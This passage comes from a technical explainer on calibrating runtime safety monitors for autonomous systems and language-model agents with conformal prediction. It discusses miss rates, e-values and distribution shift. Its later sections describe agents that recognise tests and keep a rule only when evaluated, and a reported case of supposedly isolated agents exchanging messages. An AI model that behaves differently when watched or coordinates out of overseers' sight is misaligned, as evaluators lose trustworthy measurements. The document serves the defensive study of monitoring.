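The 299 runs for α = 1 per cent equal the number of violation-free runs a tester needs to show that a violation rate is below 1 per cent. The numbers match because both calculations use the probability that 299 runs contain no event of probability 0.01. Conformal prediction therefore does not reduce the number of runs needed to rule out rare failures.

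### A map of safe and unsafe conditions

An engineer can use the method before deployment to find the conditions under which a system keeps its rule. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) does this for simulated vehicles, aircraft and medical devices. Each simulation has a few parameters, such as an aircraft's starting speed and altitude, and the user supplies a probability distribution over them. A regression, called the surrogate model, predicts the robustness value from the parameters alone.

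The algorithm starts with the whole parameter space as one region. It draws m parameter settings from the region, simulates each and calculates its robustness. Half of the simulations train the regression, and the other half provide the calibration scores, which are the absolute differences between predicted and actual robustness. The margin d is the score at position ⌈(m/2 + 1)(1 − α)⌉ (α appears as ε in the paper's results). The algorithm then finds the lowest and highest predictions anywhere in the region.

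- If the lowest prediction minus d is above zero, the region is *safe*.
- If the highest prediction plus d is below zero, the region is *unsafe*.
- Otherwise the region is *unknown*. The algorithm splits it and tests each part with new simulations, until the parts reach a minimum size.

The map shows where the failures are, which a single violation rate cannot do, but it takes many simulations. For a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the splitting method that needed the fewest simulations used 364 regions with 100 simulations each, or 36,400 in total. The method assumes each simulation is deterministic once the parameters are fixed. Calibration would still work for a language-model agent, which is not deterministic, because the scores would include the agent's randomness.

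The paper reports results at 95 per cent for eleven cases. Six use 100 simulations per region, which leaves 50 for calibration. The margin is then the 49th smallest of 50 scores, so these cases have enough data. The other five cases concern an artificial pancreas and use only 10 simulations per region, which leaves 5 for calibration. This is too few, because the margin would have to be the sixth smallest score (⌈6 × 0.95⌉ = 6) and there are only five.

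With an infinite margin, the algorithm could not have classified any region as safe, but the table lists the whole parameter space as safe in four of the five cases and 45 per cent of it in the fifth. The largest of five scores gives a coverage of 5/6, or 83 per cent. Using all ten simulations for calibration would have given at most 91 per cent.

The journal version does not resolve the problem. In *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) use the same split and formula, and again list 10 simulations per region for the pancreas. Reusing simulations from larger regions would have supplied more data, but they state that their software does not do this. Another set of experiments uses as few as 5 simulations per region.

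Both papers claim that the method can provide the required guarantee with any number of samples, but this is true only if the interval may be infinite. A finite margin at 95 per cent needs at least 19 calibration runs, or 38 simulations per region if half are used for calibration.

In the preprint's reference data for the patient who eats five meals a day, exhaustive sampling found violations in 6.6 per cent of the parameter space. If all parameter settings are equally likely, the probability of satisfying the rule is 93.4 per cent, yet the method certified the whole space as safe at the 95 per cent level. One miss does not disprove a marginal guarantee, but it is unsurprising with five calibration runs per region. The journal version omits these reference figures for three or more meals a day.

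"Unsafe" does not always have its formal meaning either. Formally, a region is unsafe if at least 95 per cent of runs in it break the rule, but according to the preprint, the software also labels a region of minimum size unsafe if it has found one violation there. This shortcut may well be sensible for a cautious engineer, but it partly explains why the "unknown" column is nearly empty.

### Choosing regions after seeing the results

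Fan and colleagues draw new simulations for every region. This precaution is important because the algorithm has already used the old simulations to decide where to split, so they would not be exchangeable with new ones. The conformal guarantee holds for a region chosen before its simulations are drawn.

The paper also claims that a run drawn from all the safe regions together satisfies the rule with probability at least 1 − α. It derives this from each region's guarantee by the law of total probability. However, each guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, while the algorithm calls a region safe only if its own calibration set gave favourable results.

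Suppose that 10 per cent of parameter settings break the rule, that these settings are scattered evenly over the space, and that the regression smooths over them and predicts success everywhere. With 50 calibration runs and the 49th score as the margin, a region passes as safe if at most one of the 50 runs breaks the rule, which has a probability of 3.4 per cent. If the region fails, the algorithm splits it, and each part has another 3.4 per cent chance of passing. After ten rounds, about 29 per cent of the space would be labelled safe, even though 10 per cent of the settings throughout it break the rule.

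A simple remedy is to draw new runs from the safe regions together once the map is final, and count violations. If none of 59 runs breaks the rule, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate in the safe part is below 5 per cent.

The same problem can arise with any conformal monitor. If a tester calibrates ten predictors on one calibration set and keeps the one with the smallest margin, that margin is likely to be small partly by chance, so the chosen predictor needs to be recalibrated on a fresh set.

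### Forecasts during a run

Lindemann and colleagues calibrate forecasts that a monitor makes during the run, which can take into account what happens after the start, unlike a map of starting conditions. Their predictor is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. It takes the states observed up to time t and forecasts the next H states. The monitor joins the observed and forecast states into one trace and calculates the robustness value of that trace.

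For example, if a rule requires an aircraft to stay at or above 750 metres, the robustness value is the lowest altitude in the relevant period minus 750. If the lowest forecast altitude is 900 metres, the forecast robustness is 150.

The *direct method* applies split conformal prediction to this one number. The score of a calibration run is its forecast robustness minus its actual robustness, with the forecast made at the same time t as in the new run. If the margin is 40 metres, the aircraft in the example has 110 metres to spare and the monitor reports "satisfied".

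The *indirect method* first calculates a margin C(τ) for each future step τ from t + 1 to t + H. The score at each step is the distance between the forecast state and the actual state, and C(τ) is the kth smallest score for that step. The monitor then finds the worst trace that stays within all the margins. For the altitude rule, this means subtracting C(τ) from the forecast altitude at each step and taking the lowest result. If the worst trace satisfies the rule, the monitor reports "satisfied".

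For this to work, all H margins must hold at once. If each fails with probability at most α/H, the probability that at least one fails is at most α, so the method uses α/H in place of α at each step. With α = 0.05 and 200 steps, α/H is 0.00025. By the formula for the smallest calibration set, the tester needs 1/0.00025 − 1 = 3,999 runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

In return, the indirect method can show an operator that the altitude might fall too low about 1.5 seconds from now, or which of several conditions in a complex rule is at risk. Its margins also remain valid when the rule changes, as long as the new rule does not extend further into the future. The direct method needs new scores for a new rule, but the tester can calculate them from the same calibration runs. Neither method requires retraining the network, which Lindemann and colleagues consider a major advantage over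 earlier monitors that learned to predict one particular rule.

### Tests on an aircraft and a car

The first test used a simulated F-16 fighter manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. The researchers varied the starting conditions at random and trained the network on 1,520 runs. They used 5,680 runs for calibration and 100 for testing, with α = 0.05. At step 230, the monitor predicted whether the aircraft would stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds.

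With the direct method, the error stayed within the margin in 96 of the 100 test runs. This agrees with the guaranteed 95 per cent, but 100 runs are a weak check, because the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the coverage is about 90 to 99 per cent. The theory is more precise than the test here, since with 5,680 calibration runs it gives a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points for the coverage between calibration sets.

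The paper also reports that in all 100 runs, a forecast above the margin implied that the aircraft kept the rule. This implication is trivially true when the forecast is below the margin, so the 100-out-of-100 result does not show how many runs the monitor cleared.

The indirect method had just enough data. With 5,680 runs and α/H = 0.00025, k is 5,680, so the margin at each of the 200 steps is the largest error in the calibration set. As expected, the indirect method's robustness estimates were more conservative than the direct method's.

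The second test used a driving simulator, in which two neural networks each steered a car through a long left turn. Because the simulator runs in real time, the researchers recorded only 1,000 runs per network and used 700 for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. One rule limited the car's distance from the centre of the lane. The other required the car to return towards the centre within five seconds of straying and to stay there for five more.

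With 200 calibration runs, the indirect method can look at most ten steps ahead, so the researchers used only the direct method. Under the first rule, the error stayed within the margin in 95 of 100 test runs for both networks, and under the second, in 98 and 92 respectively. Chance variation in the calibration set and the test runs gives this count a standard deviation of between two and three, so the 92 is not evidence against the method.

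Each of these margins applies to a single step, such as step 230 of the flight. A monitor that gives a verdict after every step needs either a margin for each step or a score that covers the whole run. With separate margins, the probability that at least one verdict is wrong can be much higher than α.

### Narrower margins

Dividing α by 200 guards against the worst case, in which the forecast fails at different steps in different runs. In practice, errors tend to occur together in the same run. If the forecast altitude is 50 metres too high at step 150, it is probably also too high at step 151.

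A single score for all the steps avoids the division. Let s(τ) be the typical size of the error at step τ, estimated from runs outside the calibration set. The score of a run is its largest error relative to this typical size:

score = maximum over τ of error(τ)/s(τ)

If C is the usual kth smallest score, the margin at step τ is C · s(τ). The largest ratio is at most C exactly when all 200 ratios are, so all the margins hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. With α at 5 per cent, this takes 19 calibration runs instead of 3,999. With the 5,680 runs of the F-16 study, the margins would come from the 5,397th smallest score instead of the largest error at each step. In 2023, Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues proposed a version that uses an additional set of runs to choose, by optimisation, the weights that make the margins as narrow as possible.

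Another improvement lets the margin depend on the situation. The office agent's forecasts may be accurate to within two minutes for short replies and ten minutes for long reports. A constant margin of six minutes is too wide for the replies and too narrow for the reports. *Quantile regression* trains the predictor to forecast a low value of the robustness that the actual value should exceed in 95 per cent of similar runs. The score is this low forecast minus the actual robustness, and calibration shifts all the low forecasts by the same C. The safety margins still differ between replies and reports because the forecasts already did. Coverage is still guaranteed only on average over replies and reports together.

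Fan et al. and Qin et al. both name quantile regression as future work. Francesca Cairoli, Nicola Paoletti and Luca Bortolussi use it in a monitor that appeared at about the same time as that of Lindemann et al., who describe how the two differ. The monitor of Cairoli et al. also guarantees an interval for the robustness value, but it assumes that the system is Markovian, and its predictor must be retrained for each new rule. The same group, with other co-authors, had earlier used conformal prediction to check forecasts of whether a system could reach an unsafe state.

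For a language-model agent, the choice between the two designs depends partly on what the predictor has to forecast. A predictor can forecast an aircraft's altitude two seconds ahead, but not the text of an agent's next twenty messages. If it is trained for a single rule, it needs to forecast only whether the agent will break that rule.

### Calibrating a learned chain

The office agent's original rule about confidential files has no natural robustness value, because a trace either contains V or it doesn't. A learned chain assigns a risk to every state, and this risk can be used as the missing value.

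The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the risk reaches a threshold. Calibration can set the threshold so that few runs break the rule without an earlier alarm. Let M be the highest risk that the chain assigns before a run ends or breaks the rule. The score is 1 − M if the run breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. If C is the kth smallest score, the monitor raises an alarm when the risk reaches 1 − C.

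If a violation occurs without an earlier alarm, M was below 1 − C, so the score was above C. By the rank argument, this happens with probability at most α. The guarantee covers the whole run, however many times the monitor checks the risk, because M is the maximum over all steps. It also holds if a person stops the agent after an alarm, because the monitor does not affect the run before the alarm.

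The tester needs runs that were not used to learn the chain. Suppose a new batch of 200 runs has the same proportions as the old one. The agent opens a confidential file in 80 runs and a second one in 20 of those, and it breaks the rule in 4, each time with the second file open. For α = 0.01, k is ⌈201 × 0.99⌉ = 199. The 196 runs without a violation all have a score of 0, so the 199th score comes from one of the four runs with a violation.

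The table compares three models. The first ignores the state and always gives a risk of 2 per cent. The second is the original chain, which treats all open files alike, and the third is the chain that distinguishes first and second files.

| Model | Highest risk before each violation | Alarm threshold | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 2.0% | 2.0% | 200 of 200 |
| Original chain | 4.8% | 4.8% | 80 of 200 |
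| Split chain | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20 of 200 |

All three monitors guarantee that at most 1 per cent of runs break the rule without an earlier alarm. The original chain badly violates the Markov assumption, which doesn't affect its guarantee but causes four times as many alarms as the split chain. The constant model has perfect coverage but no practical use, because it raises an alarm at the start of every run.

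Calibration does not correct the risk figures, so the original chain's 4.8 per cent is still far too low when a second file is open. An operator should therefore read the calibrated monitor's alarm as "above the threshold" and not rely on the percentage beside it.

For the monitor to be useful, α must also be below the violation rate. With α = 0.05, the 191st score is 0, so the threshold is 100 per cent and the monitor raises no alarm until the violation has happened. This still meets the guarantee, because only 2 per cent of runs break the rule and α allows the monitor to miss violations in up to 5 per cent of runs.

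An unlucky calibration set can have the same effect. If the true violation rate is 2 per cent, about one set of 200 runs in eleven contains at most one violation. The 199th score is then 0 even for α = 0.01, and the monitor never issues a warning. The marginal guarantee permits this because other calibration sets do better than required.

Even when calibration goes well, a monitor that misses violations in 1 per cent of all runs can miss half of the violations. To limit the share of violations missed, the tester can calibrate only on the runs that broke the rule. Lindemann and colleagues mention earlier work that used conformal prediction to control the rate of missed failures. The score is again 1 − M, and n is now the number of violations. With the four violations in the example, the smallest possible α is 1/(4 + 1), so the tester can guarantee only that the monitor misses at most 20 per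 cent of violations. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent requires 19 recorded violations, or about 950 runs if 2 per cent of runs break the rule.

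## What a verdict given during a run means

The conformal guarantee limits the share of all runs in which the monitor reports "satisfied" and the run then breaks the rule. An operator who sees "satisfied" five minutes into one of the office agent's runs will want to know how likely that run is to break the rule anyway, but the guarantee does not give that probability.

### Errors among all runs and errors among "satisfied" runs

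Take the monitor for the 30-minute rule, with α = 0.05. On average, the forecast error exceeds the margin in at most 50 of 1,000 runs. A "satisfied" verdict can only be wrong in those runs, so

P("satisfied" and violation) ≤ α

This is a *joint* probability. The operator needs the *conditional* probability, which divides it by the share of runs that get a "satisfied" verdict:

P(violation, given "satisfied") ≤ α / P("satisfied")

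If the monitor reports "satisfied" in 800 of the 1,000 runs, up to 50 of those verdicts, or 6.25 per cent, may be wrong. If it reports "satisfied" in only 100 runs, up to half of those verdicts may be wrong. Errors may well cluster among the "satisfied" verdicts, because the monitor gives that verdict when the forecast is unusually good, and such forecasts are often too optimistic.

The main theorem of Lindemann and colleagues concludes that P(the run satisfies the rule) ≥ 1 − α if the forecast robustness exceeds the margin. This is easy to misread as a statement about the run in progress. According to a footnote, all probabilities in the paper are unconditional, so this one is the same in every run, whatever the forecast. In the paper's example of a system that satisfies its rule in half of all runs, the probability is 0.5, and no forecast can raise it to 0.95. The proof does support the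 joint bound, which is that the probability of the forecast robustness exceeding the margin and the run breaking the rule is at most α.

The paper notes that the guarantee is marginal and applies to "the verification procedure". Strictly, the tester would have to draw a new calibration set for each run. The researchers used one set for all their test runs, which they consider acceptable when the set is large.

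A tester can estimate the conditional probability by recording new runs with the monitor unchanged and counting the violations among runs with a "satisfied" verdict. If 59 such runs contain no violation, the share of wrong "satisfied" verdicts is below 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the monitor reports "satisfied" in one run out of ten, collecting 59 of them takes about 590 new runs.

### When violations are rare

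As explained in the previous section, a monitor that never warns in time still meets α = 0.05 if the office agent breaks its rule about confidential files in only 2 per cent of runs. The conditional probability of a violation given the verdict "satisfied" does not reveal this failure either. If the monitor reports "satisfied" at the start of every run, that probability is also 2 per cent, although the monitor misses every violation.

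To rule out such a monitor, the tester needs the *miss rate*, the share of violating runs that get no alarm before the violation. The tester also needs the *false-alarm rate*, the share of rule-keeping runs that get an alarm, to rule out a monitor that raises an alarm on every run.

*SafetyDrift* (2026), which presents a Markov-chain monitor for agents, reports both rates for the language-model judges it uses as a comparison. A judge that looked at one step at a time caught 52.6 per cent of violations and flagged 38.2 per cent of safe traces. If the office agent's company used a judge with these rates on 10,000 runs, of which 200 broke the rule, the judge would flag about 105 of those 200 and about 3,744 of the 9,800 safe runs. Only 2.7 per cent of its alarms would be correct, so an alarm would barely raise the operator's estimate of the chance of a violation from the initial 2 per cent.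 With three steps of context, the judge caught 57.9 per cent of violations but flagged 47.1 per cent of safe traces, which would lower the share of correct alarms to 2.4 per cent.

### Calibrating on runs that broke the rule

One way to limit the miss rate, mentioned in the previous section, is to calibrate only on violating runs. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) develops this method for driver warnings and robots. The method requires that P(warning, given an unsafe outcome) ≥ 1 − α, where α is now the permitted miss rate (ε in the paper). A model predicts a safety score for each situation, such as the distance to the nearest car. The system compares this score with those of past situations that turned out to be unsafe, and warns unless it is higher than nearly all of them. The usual rank argument then applies within the unsafe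 group.

For m unsafe examples, the paper proves a miss rate of at most α + 1/(m + 1) and recommends lowering α to compensate for the extra term. With 19 examples and a target of 5 per cent, this lowers α to zero, so the system always warns. But this bound can be loose, and counting the ranks exactly gives a miss rate of ⌈α(m + 1)⌉/(m + 1), which is 1/20 for 19 examples and α = 0.05. The earlier minimum of 19 violating runs, or about 950 runs of the office agent, therefore still holds. Luo and colleagues advise using about 30 unsafe examples to keep the false-alarm rate low in practice.

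The paper also shows that a warning system that uses only the order of the scores, calibrated on m violations for a miss rate of α, has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (m + 1)α. The office agent's 200 calibration runs included only four violations, so a miss rate of 5 per cent would mean raising an alarm in at least 75 per cent of the runs that keep the rule.

In tests on driving data and robotic grasping, mostly with about 50 unsafe examples, the false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent in many set-ups. When the predictor scored safety less accurately, false alarms increased but the miss rate stayed within its limit.

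The guarantee is still marginal, so misses may come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering matters little to a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found little correlation between misses in their driving data. A company that runs the office agent 1,000 times a month is in the fleet owner's position. Every run uses the same calibrated threshold, and if the monitor never flags one kind of request, a week with many such requests could bring many misses.

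A tester who wants more protection against an unlucky calibration set can ask for a PAC guarantee on the miss rate. Luo and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how many unsafe examples this requires, and get about 600 for α = δ = 0.05. The exact binomial calculation gives only 59, provided the threshold catches all of them. Collecting 59 unsafe examples from the office agent takes about 2,950 runs, roughly three times as many as the marginal guarantee requires.

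### Guarantees for one kind of situation

A tester can calibrate on other categories of runs in the same way as on violating runs. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that if each category has its own margin, the miscoverage is at most α in every category. The tester must fix the categories before looking at the calibration runs, and at α = 0.05 each category needs at least 19 calibration runs.

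The operator would like a coverage guarantee for the narrowest category, which contains only situations identical to the present one. Vovk, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proves that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of runs. If a method did guarantee coverage of 1 − α in every situation, then in almost any situation that has zero probability of recurring exactly, each possible outcome would be in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. A run either keeps the rule or breaks it, so with α = 0.05 the set would contain both outcomes at least 90 per cent of the time, and the monitor would then have to report "inconclusive". For a numerical forecast such as a robustness value, the interval would be infinitely long at least 95 per cent of the time.

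A guarantee for every distribution must hold even if runs from a tiny group of situations around the present one end differently from all the others. The sample might contain no runs from that group, so we cannot tell from the data whether such a group exists.

A tester can give a guarantee for a situation that recurs by calibrating on earlier runs in the same situation. An agent's trace is a sequence of words and actions, so any trace can recur in theory, but a long one almost never does. The states of an abstraction recur often. A company can therefore get a guarantee for runs in which the office agent opens a second confidential file, but not one specific to the exact messages the agent had read and written beforehand.

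*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines a compromise in which coverage must hold for every group that makes up at least a share g of all runs. A simple method is to limit errors to at most αg of all runs. Even if all the errors fall in one group of share g, the error rate in that group is then at most αg/g = α. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5 per cent in every group that makes up at least 10 per cent of runs, the tester calibrates at 0.5 per cent, which takes at least 199 runs. The paper proves that no method can produce substantially narrower intervals than this simple one.

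Naming the groups that matter is usually better. Runs in which the office agent opens a second file make up 10 per cent of the total, so collecting 19 of them takes about 190 runs, nearly as many as the 199 the crude method needs. But the crude method sets the margin for every run to the largest error in the whole sample, while separate calibration uses only the errors from runs with a second file. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists further options from recent work, including coverage averaged with chosen weights.

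### Checking at every step

A forecast's margin holds only at the moment for which the tester calibrated it, but a monitor usually checks many times. Suppose it checks the 30-minute rule once a minute, 20 times in all, and each check has its own margin with α = 0.05. At least one margin fails in 5 per cent of runs if the margins always fail together, in 64 per cent if they fail independently, and in every run in the worst case. A monitor that settles on the first "satisfied" verdict is especially vulnerable to such failures, because it acts on whichever forecast happens to be favourable first.

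*Who Drifted* (2026) measures this effect in a related setting, where a test repeatedly checks a stream of evaluation results for a change in the system or in the judge that scores it. An ordinary significance test, repeated without correction, raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67 per cent from another. A test designed for continuous checking did so on 3 per cent.

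Dividing α by the number of checks, as the indirect method does for its forecast steps, would require at least 399 calibration runs for 20 checks. It also requires a limit on the number of checks, and an agent's run may not have one. The tester could instead give the first check α/2, the second α/4 and so on, so that the total never exceeds α, but the tenth check would then require at least 20,479 calibration runs.

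A single score for the whole run, the other repair from the previous section, needs no such maximum. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply it to agents built on language models. A second model, the *verifier*, scores the agent's work after each step, and the method turns the scores so far into one number, M, that measures the evidence that the run will fail. The monitor raises an alarm when M exceeds a threshold c. To set c, the tester needs only the maximum of M from each successful calibration run. For n successful runs, c is the kth smallest maximum, where k is the smallest number for which

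P(at least k successes in n trials with success probability 1 − α) ≤ δ

With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the monitor then raises an alarm in at most a fraction α of successful runs, however long they are. The threshold is finite only if n is at least ln δ / ln(1 − α), so for α = δ = 0.05, n must again be at least 59.

Sadhuka and colleagues mention that the same method can control missed failures if the two kinds of run swap roles. For the office agent, M would then measure the evidence that the run will keep the rule, and the tester would calibrate c on violating runs. At most a share α of violating runs would ever get a "satisfied" verdict. A monitor that may report "satisfied" early needs this kind of guarantee.

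### Sequential tests with e-values

Sadhuka and colleagues also explain how to choose M so that it grows quickly in runs that will fail. M is the probability of the scores so far in failing runs divided by their probability in successful runs. Wald's sequential test uses the same kind of ratio, but its evidence comes from many runs instead of from the steps of one run.

Suppose a verifier flags each step independently, with probability 0.3 in the office agent's violating runs and 0.1 in its other runs. M starts at 1. Each flagged step multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each unflagged step by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the verifier flags the first, second and fourth steps but not the third, M is 21 after the fourth step.

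In a run that keeps the rule, the expected value of M after the next step equals its present value, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 = 1. A statistic that cannot be negative and has an expected value of at most 1 in such runs is called an *e-value*. M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one euro in a fair game and cannot go into debt. *Ville's inequality*, from 1939, says that such a gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding 20 euros. In general,

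P(M ever reaches 1/α, given that the run keeps the rule) ≤ α

The monitor can check after every step, raise an alarm when M reaches 20, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent.

If the alarm is raised at M = 20 for an agent with a 2 per cent violation rate, the probability of a violation is about 29 per cent, not 95 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a violation are M times the odds before the run, which gives 20 × 2/98, or about 0.41. M would have to reach 931 before a violation was 95 per cent likely.

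Ville's inequality also requires the true probabilities. In practice the tester has to estimate them, and Sadhuka and colleagues do so with a simple classifier for each step. They tested the method on six datasets of mathematics problems and factual questions, and in a typical experiment they used a fifth of the runs for calibration. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the target was a false-alarm rate of at most 40 per cent:

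| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's raw score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The calibrated threshold kept false alarms within the limit even though the ratios were only estimates. The threshold from Ville's inequality slightly exceeded the limit here and also failed to stay within it on a set of mathematics problems. In these tests, "failure" means a wrong final answer. Sadhuka and colleagues mention detecting unsafe runs early as a future use.

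The ratio may not be worth the extra work. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score, using mathematics problems and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The simple threshold caught about as many failures overall and raised its alarms earlier, on average about halfway through a faulty mathematical solution. At targets of 5 and 10 per cent, E-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate for one of the two models that solved the mathematics problems.

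This seems to conflict with the findings of Sadhuka and colleagues, whose method stopped failing runs earlier than the simple threshold did. Part of the difference may come from how the two papers measure delay. Schirmer and colleagues average it only over the failures a monitor catches, so catching extra failures late makes a monitor look slower.

The verifier's quality mattered more than the choice of test. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a verifier trained to check mathematical steps with the model's own confidence in its words, the share of failures caught fell from over 90 to about 50 per cent, at a false-alarm rate near 30 per cent. A single calibrated threshold is therefore a sensible starting point for an agent with few recorded violations.

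*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses e-values across many tasks to decide when a language model may act on its own answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method never approves a setting before it is safe, provided a setting, once safe, stays safe for the period in question.

### A complete verdict

Suppose the office agent's company uses 200 runs to learn the chain that distinguishes first and second files. It then records 3,000 new runs of version 4.2 of the agent, each on a task drawn at random from the third-quarter log, and 60 of them break the rule. For each of these 60 runs, the company notes the highest risk the chain assigned before the violation. The lowest of the 60 values is 20 per cent, so the company sets the alarm threshold at 20 per cent.

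If more than 5 per cent of violations escaped this threshold, the chance that none of 60 violating runs escaped it would be less than 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. The miss rate is therefore at most 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05).

To find out what an alarm means for the operator, the company runs the finished monitor on 1,000 further tasks from the same log. The monitor raises an alarm in 100 runs, and 20 of those break the rule. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk of a violation after an alarm is 13 to 29 per cent. None of the other 900 runs breaks the rule, so the risk in a run without an alarm is below 0.34 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

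When the agent opens a second confidential file, the monitor could then display this verdict:

> The verdict is inconclusive, with an alarm. About 20 per cent of runs with this alarm (95 per cent interval 13 to 29 per cent) break the rule "never send a message outside the company while a confidential file is open". This estimate comes from 1,000 test runs of office agent version 4.2 on tasks drawn at random from the third-quarter log. The monitor tracks only whether a first or second confidential file is open or closed, using a chain learned from 200 runs. Its threshold was set on 3,000 other runs with 60 violations. At this threshold, the monitor misses at most 5 per cent of violations (α = 0.05), unless those 3,000 runs were an unlucky sample, which had a probability of at most 5 per cent (δ = 0.05).

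## When test runs and deployed runs differ

The example verdict specifies version 4.2 of the office agent and the third-quarter log because its percentages hold only for runs from that source. Runs from any other source may not be exchangeable with the recorded ones. Lindemann and colleagues list the shift from training to deployment as one reason learned components are fragile. For agents, exchangeability can fail in several ways, and a tester can correct for only some of them by calculation.

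### Changes in the agent or its tasks

A new model version, prompt or tool changes the distribution of the agent's runs. A sign of this change is that scores from before and after the update differ more than they would if the runs were shuffled between the two periods. A vendor may update a model without changing its name, so it is sensible to repeat a fixed set of tasks regularly and compare the results.

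The mix of tasks can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose strangers write to the office agent in 5 per cent of the calibration runs. The conformal margin fails in 20 per cent of those runs and in 4.2 per cent of the others, or 5 per cent overall. If strangers later write in 20 per cent of runs, the margin fails in 7.4 per cent overall. The tester can see this change in the incoming mail before knowing how any run ends.

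In *covariate shift*, the second kind of change, the inputs arrive in new proportions but the agent responds to each input as before. A new model version usually changes the responses as well.

### Agents that recognise a test

Suppose the office agent recognises four in five test tasks as tests and always keeps the rule on those, but breaks it in 5 per cent of the runs it takes for real work. The violation rate is then 1 per cent in testing and 5 per cent in deployment. Running more tests narrows the confidence interval around 1 per cent, not 5 per cent.

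In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from deployment. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Both models and humans did better on agent transcripts than on chats. The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

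An agent may recognise a test and still behave as it would in deployment. Signs that its behaviour does differ include a violation rate that rises as the test tasks become more realistic, and unusually careful actions after its written reasoning mentions being tested. The absence of such remarks is only weak evidence against a difference, since the agent may not write down everything that affects its choices.

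### Runs that influence one another

Runs are not independent when agents share a memory, a file store or a way to send messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. This kind of influence makes scores cluster, so that scores from the same session or afternoon are more alike than scores from different days.

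The tester should then treat the whole group as one sample. If 200 runs come from 20 sessions, and the runs in each session share notes, the tester has only 20 calibration scores, just above the minimum of 19 for α = 0.05. If notes also pass from session to session, the tester has only one long trace.

Steps within a run cause the same problem. The 200 office traces used to learn the first chain contain 1,200 steps, but a run that begins with an odd request may produce large forecast errors throughout. If scores within a run have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 steps are equivalent to about 340 independent ones, by the formula for repeated tasks. A margin calibrated on steps also limits the errors per step, not per run.

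### A monitor that changes its own data

A monitor that intervenes also changes the runs that the company records. For example, the calibrated monitor raises an alarm whenever the agent opens a second confidential file. This happened in 20 of 200 runs, and 4 of those 20 had a violation. The company now lets the monitor stop the agent at each alarm, and the log lists the stopped runs as finished.

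In the next batch of 200 runs, the log records 20 second openings and no violations. If the company recalibrates on this batch, every run has a score of 0, so the alarm threshold rises to 100 per cent, the monitor never warns again, and the violations return. The sign of this problem is that recorded violations fall only in situations where the monitor acts.

A stopped run should be logged as having an unknown outcome. To find out what would have happened, the company can let a random quarter of the stopped runs continue in a copy of the mailbox that delivers no mail, and count each of them four times. This gives about five informative runs per batch, with perhaps one violation among them. The agent must not notice that it is working in a copy.

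Interventions also affect the rest of the run. An agent that receives the reply "sending blocked" may wait, ask for approval or look for another route. If no calibration run contains such a reply, the calibration covers the run only up to the first intervention. The tester has to record new runs with the monitor on to cover the rest, and repeat this each time the threshold changes.

### Detecting a shift

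A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of runs could plausibly come from one distribution. The number of runs needed depends on what the tester compares. Suppose an update doubles the violation rate from 2 to 4 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a tester comparing the two rates needs about 1,140 runs from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, by which point the new version will have broken the rule about 46 times.

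Testers can detect changes in common events much sooner. If the share of runs in which the agent opens a confidential file rises from 40 to 60 per cent, about 100 old runs and 100 new ones are enough to detect the change. The tester can also train a classifier to tell old runs from new ones. If it correctly classifies clearly more than half of the held-out runs, the distributions differ. The difference may be harmless, such as a new way of greeting customers.

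A *conformal test martingale* checks for a change after every run. The software calculates the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score. While the runs are exchangeable, and if the software breaks ties at random, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier shares were. The tester bets against this, as described for e-values. A bet might multiply the stake by 3 when the share is at most 0.1 and by 7/9 otherwise, which leaves the stake's expected value unchanged. By Ville's inequality, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times its initial value while the runs remain exchangeable.

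Suppose the tester has a large stock of old scores, and after an update 30 per cent of runs score in what used to be the top tenth. The stake then reaches 20 after about 20 runs. If only 15 per cent of runs do, the same bet shrinks the stake, and even the best bet for that change takes about 245 runs to reach 20. The evidence also fades over time, because the shifted runs join the stock and make later shifted runs look normal.

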